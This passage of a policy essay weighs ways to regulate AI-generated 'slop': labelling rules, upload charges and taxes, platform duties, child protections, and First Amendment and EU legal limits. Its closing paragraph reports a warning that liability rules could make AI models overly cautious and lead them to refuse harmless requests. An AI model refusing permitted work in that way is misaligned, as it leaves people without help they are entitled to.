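Supporters of labelling also argue that it makes enforcement easier, because a missing label gives a platform or regulator a simple reason to act. To punish an invented news story as fraud, an investigator may have to prove that somebody meant to deceive and caused harm. Under a labelling law, the investigator only has to prove that AI made a realistic video and that its professional maker did not disclose this. Some of China's account penalties work this way. In the EU, however, authorities would still have to find the producer, and small businesses face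 low maximum fines.

### Work that is partly made with AI

A second objection is that almost all work now involves some AI, so labels will soon be so common that readers will learn almost nothing from them. If 90 of 100 articles are labelled, and all 10 slop articles are among those 90, a labelled article has an 11% chance of being slop, compared with 10% for articles overall.

The EU rules try to avoid this by excluding minor uses, such as colour correction and noise reduction. Sekwenz describes two icons in a March 2026 draft of the EU code. "AI GENERATED" is for content in which a person only wrote the prompt, and "AI MODIFIED" is for human work that AI has partly changed. A viewer who wanted to avoid slop could then focus on avoiding content with the first icon. Sekwenz argues that beauty filters, face swaps and extended backgrounds will remain hard to classify, and that what matters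 is whether AI changed the meaning of the content. The icons also can't show how much thought went into a prompt or how many results the maker rejected.

Mistakes in labelling can hurt honest creators. Sekwenz cites a study of TikTok's warnings about COVID-19 in which researchers checked videos by hand. Of these videos, 37.3% contained harmless information but carried a warning, and another 7.7% were harmful or misleading but carried none. If platforms show labelled videos to fewer people, a wrong label reduces the creator's views and income, so a labelling law also needs a quick way to appeal.

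### New York's newsroom bill

New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026, and the bill was still awaiting the governor's decision in early October. It would require a prominent label on news content that generative AI "substantially" created. The state attorney general could seek $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one, and could ask a court to stop publication. The bill's definition of news media includes weather, sport and entertainment, as well as independent newsletters and podcasts.

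Supporters describe the bill as a transparency measure that would restore trust in journalism. The bill also has an economic aim. According to its text, the government has a strong interest in preserving "human news work" and must stop companies from using AI at the expense of newsroom jobs. That aim goes beyond giving readers a choice, because readers might ignore the loss of journalists' work to AI even if every article had an accurate label.

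*A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the bill never defines "substantially", so editors would have to guess whether AI transcription or translation counts. The bill exempts content that qualifies for copyright, but that depends on how much a human author contributed, which US authorities decide case by case. R Street expects editors to label everything or give up AI. It also argues that the law would be unconstitutional.

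R Street's strongest practical point is that small publishers would find labelling laws harder to comply with. In a 2023 survey, about 70% of journalists said their organisations used generative AI for tasks such as transcribing interviews and drafting headlines. A two-person local site can't hire lawyers to review these uses, as a national newspaper can. If the site wrongly left the label off one article a week for a year, and each omission counted as a separate offence, the fines could reach $256,000. That risk alone might persuade its owners to stop using a tool that lets them cover council meetings they could not otherwise attend.

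Defenders of the law could reply that R Street exaggerates the uncertainty. An article that a journalist reported and wrote, using AI only for the transcript, would almost certainly qualify for copyright and need no label. The law would mainly affect sites that publish AI articles with little human work, which are roughly the sites it should target. But an editor would still have to apply a disputed legal test to articles between those extremes, and a mistake could be expensive.

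The EU's exemption is easier for a newsroom to use than New York's. An editor knows whether someone checked the facts in an AI-assisted article, but may not know whether the article qualifies for copyright. New York could adopt the EU's test to reduce the burden on small publishers while still requiring labels on unreviewed articles. The state would still have trouble enforcing the law against content farms abroad, some of which publish under the names of invented journalists.

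## Taxes, liability and platform duties, and the limits set by free speech

Labels leave viewers to avoid slop themselves. Stronger laws would make slop less profitable, let injured people sue, or restrict what platforms may recommend and pay for. Zhang and Zhang match one tool to each of the three market failures in their model. A tax makes producers pay for the harm they cause, provenance rules make content easier to check, and a legal duty makes the platform weigh users' welfare against its own profit. In the model, the three tools together can produce the best possible outcome. Actual proposals match these tools only loosely.

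### A tax on AI companies

The technologist Mike Pepi set out the best-known tax proposal in *The Slop Tax, a Brief Introduction*. AI companies worth more than about $1 billion would pay around 1% of their market value every year, on a scale from 0.5% to 1.2%. The money would fund a public trust for artists, cultural institutions and others whose work slop displaces. Pepi's model is the New Deal, under which the US government paid artists and writers during the Depression.

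Pepi tentatively estimates that the tax would raise $200 billion a year, about 950 times the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts. At a rate of 1%, the taxed companies would have to be worth $20 trillion in total, so much of the money would come from businesses that have little to do with slop.

The tax would compensate people outside the transaction, the subject of the fifth premise, but it would do little to discourage slop. A company worth $2 trillion would owe $20 billion whether its users made a million junk videos or a billion. Similarly, in many European countries, buyers of blank discs or phones pay artists a levy for private copying, which is the same however much the buyers copy.

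Pepi also proposes taxing the revenue of platforms that do nothing to stop slop from spreading, which would give them an incentive to act. But an official would have to decide whether a platform had done enough, which requires a definition of slop.

### A charge for each upload

*Taxing the Slop* favors charging producers by volume but leaves open whether the maker of an AI model or the businesses that build on it should pay. The simplest version would charge whoever uploads each item. At one cent per upload, a producer of 100,000 items would pay $1,000, while someone who posts 200 family photographs and videos a year would pay $2.

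Whether $1,000 matters depends on how the producer earns money:

expected profit per upload = chance of a hit × earnings from a hit − production cost − charge.

Suppose one video in 10,000 becomes a hit and earns $5,000, the rest earn nothing, and each costs five cents to make. The average video earns 50 cents, so the one-cent charge cuts the producer's average profit per video from 45 cents to 44. On 100,000 videos, the producer still makes about $44,000. The charge would have to exceed 45 cents to make the business unprofitable, and the family would then pay more than $90 a year.

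Now suppose a producer of background music earns about 0.8 cents from each track and spends 0.2 cents making it. A one-cent upload charge would turn a profit of 0.6 cents per track into a loss of 0.4 cents. Such a charge could therefore work against slop that earns a little from each of many items, as email postage might have worked against spam, but not where a few hits earn enough to cover the rest. At that rate, Bandar Apna Dost, the monkey channel that Kapwing estimated might earn $4.25 million a year, would have paid about $5 for its 500 or so videos.

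A higher rate for heavy users would spare families, but producers could split their uploads among many accounts. If the first 100 items a month were free, an operator with 1,000 accounts could post 100,000 a month without paying. Preventing this would require identity checks, which would burden people who have good reasons to post anonymously.

An upload charge also suits congestion better than other harms. The time a video wastes depends on how many people watch it, but an upload charge doesn't. If a thousand people each lose two seconds to a video, and their time is worth $10 an hour, the loss is about $5.60, far more than a one-cent charge. A tax on advertising revenue would follow views more closely, but it would tax popular, high-quality work just as heavily.

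The simulation by Zhang and Zhang is little help in setting a tax rate. Their "tax" raised welfare by 0.8% and cut low-quality content's share of attention from 77% to 66%. But they modeled it as an increase in the platform's share of revenue, which cuts payments to good and bad producers alike. They did not test a tax on low-quality content alone.

### What existing law already covers

Some lawyers doubt new statutes are necessary. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general law on fraud, contracts and injuries can deal with new technology, and that legislatures tend to panic, as they did over comic books and video games. Much deceptive slop is already illegal. According to Bloomberg Law, the FTC applies its rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies to fraud that uses AI, and the FCC applies its robocall rules to AI voices. An FTC rule in force since October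 2024 bans fake customer reviews, including those written by AI.

The law is toughest on sexual deepfakes. Publishing one without the subject's consent is a federal crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or three if the subject is a minor. Since May 2026 the FTC has been able to seek $53,088 per violation from platforms that fail to remove such material within 48 hours of a valid request.

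These laws cover deception, impersonation and abuse, but most slop involves none of them. The cartoon about the unfaithful cat deceives nobody, and an unchecked travel guide may be accurate. The invented story about French banknotes was false, but it was not used to sell readers anything, and American law often protects falsehoods that are not part of a fraud. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals.

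Private lawsuits also need someone who has lost enough to sue. A viewer who wastes ten seconds loses about three cents if their time is worth $10 an hour. A million viewers would together lose about $28,000, but none has a claim worth bringing alone, and a court might not consider a few wasted seconds an injury. This is the main weakness in Dickinson's argument as it applies to slop, because general law works best when harm falls heavily on identifiable people.

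Suing the platform is usually no easier. Section 230, which protects platforms that remove content, also generally prevents courts from treating them as the publisher of what their users upload. Courts have not settled whether it protects a platform whose own AI tools made the video.

Congress has considered wider liability, though mostly for harms other than low-quality content. The NO FAKES Act, which was due for a Senate committee vote in June 2026, would create a federal right over AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) puts platforms' potential liability at up to $750,000 per work. A singer could use this right against a clone of their voice, but not against thousands of generic AI songs that reduced their royalties.

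Another proposal, from Senator Marsha Blackburn, would let officials and private parties sue AI developers over defective design or failure to warn, according to a critical article in Reason (2025). That might help someone injured by a chatbot, but it would be harder to prove a video generator defective when the only complaint is that customers use it to make low-quality videos.

The FTC tried to hold a toolmaker responsible in 2024, when it took action against Rytr, a writing service that could generate detailed customer reviews in bulk. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the resulting order aside.

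Consumer law could be more useful for holding platforms to their own promises. A bill described by the Rhode Island General Assembly would make it a deceptive trade practice for a platform to lie about how neutral or "organic" its feed is. Under the same principle, a regulator could penalise a platform that promised to keep slop out of its recommendations and knowingly did not. The platform would have supplied the definition of slop itself, although it might respond to the risk of penalties by promising less.

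### Duties on platforms

Zhang and Zhang's third tool is a duty to users, which they write in simplified form as

platform's goal = (1 − α) × profit + α × (benefit of good content − harm of bad content).

A higher α means a stricter duty. In the earlier example, removing slop would cost a platform $2,000 a day but save outsiders $10,000. If the duty counted harm to outsiders, the platform would remove the slop once α exceeded one-sixth. No court could observe how much weight a company gave to the public's welfare, so practical proposals require specific actions instead.

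A law could require platforms to let users turn off AI content, so that people who dislike it could avoid it without deciding for anyone else. Neither YouTube nor Meta offered a clear-cut filter in January 2026, according to an AFP report in Space Daily. The SAFE for All Act, a bill summarised by BillTrack50, would require a similar switch for algorithmic recommendations and autoplay, though it doesn't mention AI content.

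The default setting would matter more than whether viewers have a switch to hide AI content. Suppose detection catches 80% of slop. If 5% of viewers choose to hide AI content, slop loses about 4% of its views. If the platform hides it from everyone and 30% choose to see it again, slop loses 56%. Hiding AI content by default would reduce producers' income far more, but it would also do far more damage to careful AI work.

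**A ban on paying for mass-produced content.** YouTube already refuses to share advertising revenue with the producers of some mass-produced videos, and a law could require every large platform to do the same. This would test the fourth premise, that producers give up when slop stops earning them money. The law would also have to stop platforms from selling advertisements beside these videos to remove the platforms' own incentive.

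**Published figures and outside audits.** Platforms now choose which numbers to release, and most report removals. Zhang and Zhang propose a more useful measure, the share of all impressions that goes to low-quality content. A law could avoid disputes over what counts as low quality by requiring platforms to report the share of views that goes to content they believe is AI-made. An auditor could check a random sample and confirm that the platform had not changed its classifier between reports.

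American lawmakers have begun to require audits of AI products, but mainly to protect children from chatbots. A California law signed in September 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits, as Tobey and colleagues explain. A U.S. Senate bill, the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), introduced by Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would require audits and parental settings for certain AI systems.

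**Protections for children.** The most specific demands about slop come from Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, which sent YouTube a letter in April 2026 signed by 135 organisations and 102 experts. It asked the company to label all AI content, bar it from YouTube Kids and from other videos made for children, stop recommending it to anyone under 18, and stop investing in AI videos for children. It also asked for a parental switch to hide AI content, turned on by default. The letter cites a report that 40% of the videos recommended after popular preschool shows contained AI content.

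These demands would be easier to enforce than a ban on low-quality videos, but they would exclude good ones too. An animator who spent months on an AI-assisted film about the planets could not show it on YouTube Kids. Fairplay argues that nobody has shown AI slop to be safe for children. That lack of proof is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that all AI animation harms them.

California has taken a broader approach. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of child-protection bills, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Lawmakers had just passed a ban on algorithmic recommendations to users under 16, according to MediaPost's *California Lawmakers Pass Ban On 'Addictive' Features* (2026). Such a ban removes recommended slop along with every other recommendation, so nobody has to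 define slop. It may do less for toddlers, who often watch on a parent's account.

In 2020, Tubefilter described a narrower bill by Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal that would have banned platforms from recommending sponsored content to users under 16. The bill never became law, but it shows that a rule can depend on who pays for content and who watches it, which are easier to establish than its quality.

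### Writing a definition of slop into law

A legal definition has to let a producer know in advance whether a video breaks the law. Silbey and Hartzog's three-part test treats slop as a matter of degree. In a passage that Solove (2026) quotes in *What's AI Slop?*, they argue that the concept is useful for policymaking because it separates harmful output from meaningful human work. The concept can guide lawmakers towards harms such as flooded archives, but it is not precise enough to decide a case. Even the expert writers in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* often disagreed about whether a passage was slop.

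Lawmakers could instead regulate something easier to observe that often accompanies slop. Each substitute has predictable gaps:

| Rule depends on | Would catch | Would miss | Would also affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of uploads | A channel that posts 50 videos a day | A slop channel with a few very popular videos | News agencies and photo archives |
| Lack of human review | Ten thousand unchecked travel guides | A careless cartoon that its maker watched once | Useful automatic alerts |
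| Deception | A realistic video of an invented coup | The cat cartoon | Satire, if the law is badly drafted |
| Use of AI | Most slop, if detection works | Files that detectors fail to recognise | Careful AI art |

The number of uploads is the easiest criterion to prove and to evade. Whether anyone reviewed the videos is closer to what makes slop objectionable, but an investigator would have to find out what happened before publication. Combining criteria would be more accurate. For example, a rule might withhold payment only from accounts that post more than a set number of AI videos a month and cannot name anyone who checked them, though it would still miss the monkey channel.

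### The First Amendment and platforms' choices

The US Constitution's First Amendment limits government regulation of speech, so it restricts laws against slop but not YouTube's own rules. The leading case on platforms is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own standards to select and rank posts in a main feed. Government may not interfere simply to produce a mix of speech it prefers.

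This reasoning protects a platform whether it removes slop or chooses to show it, so a law requiring YouTube to recommend better videos would face a serious challenge. But the majority did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. A platform that promotes slop only because its software predicts that users will click on it may have a weaker claim to be making an editorial choice.

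Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in a separate opinion, which the Knight First Amendment Institute discusses in an essay on AI speech. If a company tells an AI tool to remove posts that favour a particular candidate, the tool carries out a human choice. Barrett asked whether any person has made an expressive choice if the company only tells the tool to remove "hateful content" and lets it decide what that means. The same question would arise if a platform told an AI model to remove slop.

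Speech does not lose constitutional protection because it is low-quality. In *Winters v. New York* (1948), the Supreme Court protected crime magazines even though it saw no possible value to society in them. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), it refused to let the government create new categories of unprotected speech by weighing the value of speech against its harm to society. Even laws meant to protect children can fail, as when the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

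Taxes and payment rules can also violate the First Amendment. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink used by publications but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large newspapers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983, partly because it singled out such a small group. An upload charge with a generous free allowance could meet the same objection. In 1991 the Court also struck down a New York law that took away criminals' income from books about their crimes, because it placed a financial burden on speech based on its content. A ban on paying for "low-quality" videos would be vulnerable for the same reason, while a limit that applied to every kind of upload would be easier to defend.

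By September 2026, 33 states had passed laws on AI in elections, according to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Huang & Liu on the First AI-Saturated Election* (2026). But Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that federal courts blocked California and Hawaii laws against deceptive AI content in elections because they could discourage parody and satire. If those laws are too broad, a law against merely low-quality content would probably be even harder to defend in court.

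### Required disclosures

Government has more freedom to require businesses to state facts. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), it may make advertisers disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and does not unduly burden them. How far this rule extends beyond advertising is disputed. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether making platforms explain each removal would unduly burden their expression. That question matters for any law on AI slop that includes a right to an explanation.

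A duty to publish figures would need to avoid the problem with an earlier California law, which required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that those reports probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects, and X, which had sued, obtained a settlement. Requiring reports on "low-quality content" would be risky for the same reason. The share of views going to files that carry a machine-readable AI mark would be a safer figure to require because it is closer to a plain fact.

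### Whether machine output is speech

If AI output were not protected speech, legislatures could regulate it more freely. The Knight Institute essay proposes that courts borrow a test from copyright law, which does not recognise a machine as an author. Courts would ask how much a person contributed to the expression, and how predictably the output followed from that person's choices.

A journalist who uses AI to tighten her own article would pass. An artist who generates hundreds of images and arranges some of them into a composition would have protection only for the selection and arrangement. A site that publishes hundreds of AI articles a day with nominal review would presumably fail, unless it could show that its reviewers made real editorial choices. The essay would presume that anyone who produces ordinary evidence of their work, such as drafts or a record of their prompts, is a speaker,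 to avoid discouraging honest people.

The strongest objection is based on the audience's right to receive information, which the First Amendment has often protected. Legal scholars including Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley have argued that readers' interests justify protecting AI output. The essay replies that the cases protecting that right involved human speakers, and it cites a ruling that people had no right to listen to captive macaques. But unlike a macaque's calls, an AI article can explain tax law or tell a story, and readers can use it much as they use a human one. At least one district court has rejected a company's claim that its chatbot's output was protected, but it did so at an early stage of the case, and higher courts have not settled the question.

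Even if courts adopted the essay's test, it would cover less slop than its supporters might hope. The maker of the cat cartoon may have written the plot and chosen the best of several versions. Bulk producers could spend a few seconds on selection for each item and keep a record of it as evidence. The platform would also still have the right to choose what to recommend. The essay's argument is stronger for fully automatic sites and swarms of political accounts, where no person decides what each item says.

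### European law

European law also protects poor and offensive expression, but it allows more regulation than American law does. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction must have a clear basis in law, pursue a recognised aim such as protecting other people's rights, and be necessary and proportionate. Courts can therefore weigh the burden of a modest duty on a large company against the duty's benefits, whereas an American court might reject the duty because it depends on content. A vague ban on slop could still fail, since people could not tell in advance what it prohibited.

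The EU has mostly regulated how platforms operate. The Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to assess risks to society, undergo independent audits every year, give approved researchers access to data, and offer at least one feed not based on profiling the user. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. The risks listed in the Act include harm to children and to public debate, which covers some slop but not content that is merely dull. The Act also bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post.

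For AI content, TechnoLlama's *Why AI slop is taking over the world* points to the AI Act's transparency duties as the EU's answer. The European Parliament wants to go further on deepfakes. Its *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* summarises a 2026 resolution that calls for a clear obligation on digital services to act against fakes that use a person's face or voice without consent. The resolution is not binding, and it concerns identifiable victims rather than low-quality content in general.

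Europe also has rules that favour some content over other content. On-demand video services such as Netflix must fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works, and governments may make them help fund European production. A similar quota for human-made work would not require anyone to judge quality, but services would need a reliable way to prove who made each item.

### Wider objections to regulation

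**Rules can favour large firms.** Dickinson gives the example of Mississippi's age-verification law. Bluesky, a small social network, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $500,000 audit is 10% of annual revenue for a service that earns $5 million, and 0.0005% for one that earns $100 billion.

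Lawmakers can exempt small services. The AI Labeling Act of 2026, a Senate bill described in Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026), would apply its platform duties only to services that earn over $1.5 billion a year or have at least 10 million monthly users in the United States. Some producers would then move to smaller services, but they would reach fewer people there. It is harder to answer Dickinson's other warning, that large companies have more at stake than individual voters and can shape the rules in their own favour. But the same imbalance exists without regulation, because slop also spreads small losses over millions of people who have little reason to organise.

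**Governments can misuse the rules.** Officials with the power to remove low-grade content, as in China's campaign against "digital swill", could also use it to remove criticism. Rules on payments, data and user controls are safer because they don't require officials to approve individual videos, but a government could still investigate only the platforms that annoy it. Independent courts and published reasons for each penalty would reduce that risk.

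**Laws age quickly.** A definition based on today's video generators could soon miss programs that draw each frame with code. Zhang and Zhang expect a tax to change what people invent, so any fixed rate would become wrong over time. They suggest adjusting it automatically:

new rate = old rate + adjustment factor × (pollution index − target) ÷ target.

If the rate is one cent, the factor is half a cent and the index is 20% above its target, the rate rises to 1.1 cents. This formula would change the rate faster than a legislature could, but people would then argue about the index instead. Platforms would supply much of the data, and someone would still have to decide which content counted as pollution. An expiry date is a simpler protection, because lawmakers would have to look at the results before renewing the law.

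**Rules can damage useful AI.** Curl and Rozenshtein warn that strict content rules and unclear liability could make AI models too cautious to be good tutors or research assistants. They also note that interventions become less precise the further they are from the final use. A tax on AI companies affects a hospital's software as well as a slop farm's, and a liability rule for toolmakers could lead them to refuse harmless requests. A rule about what large platforms pay for would not affect the tools. A grandmother could still make a cartoon for her family, and the niche work that Kommers and colleagues value would still be available, but a producer who posted thousands of unchecked videos would no longer receive a share of advertising revenue.
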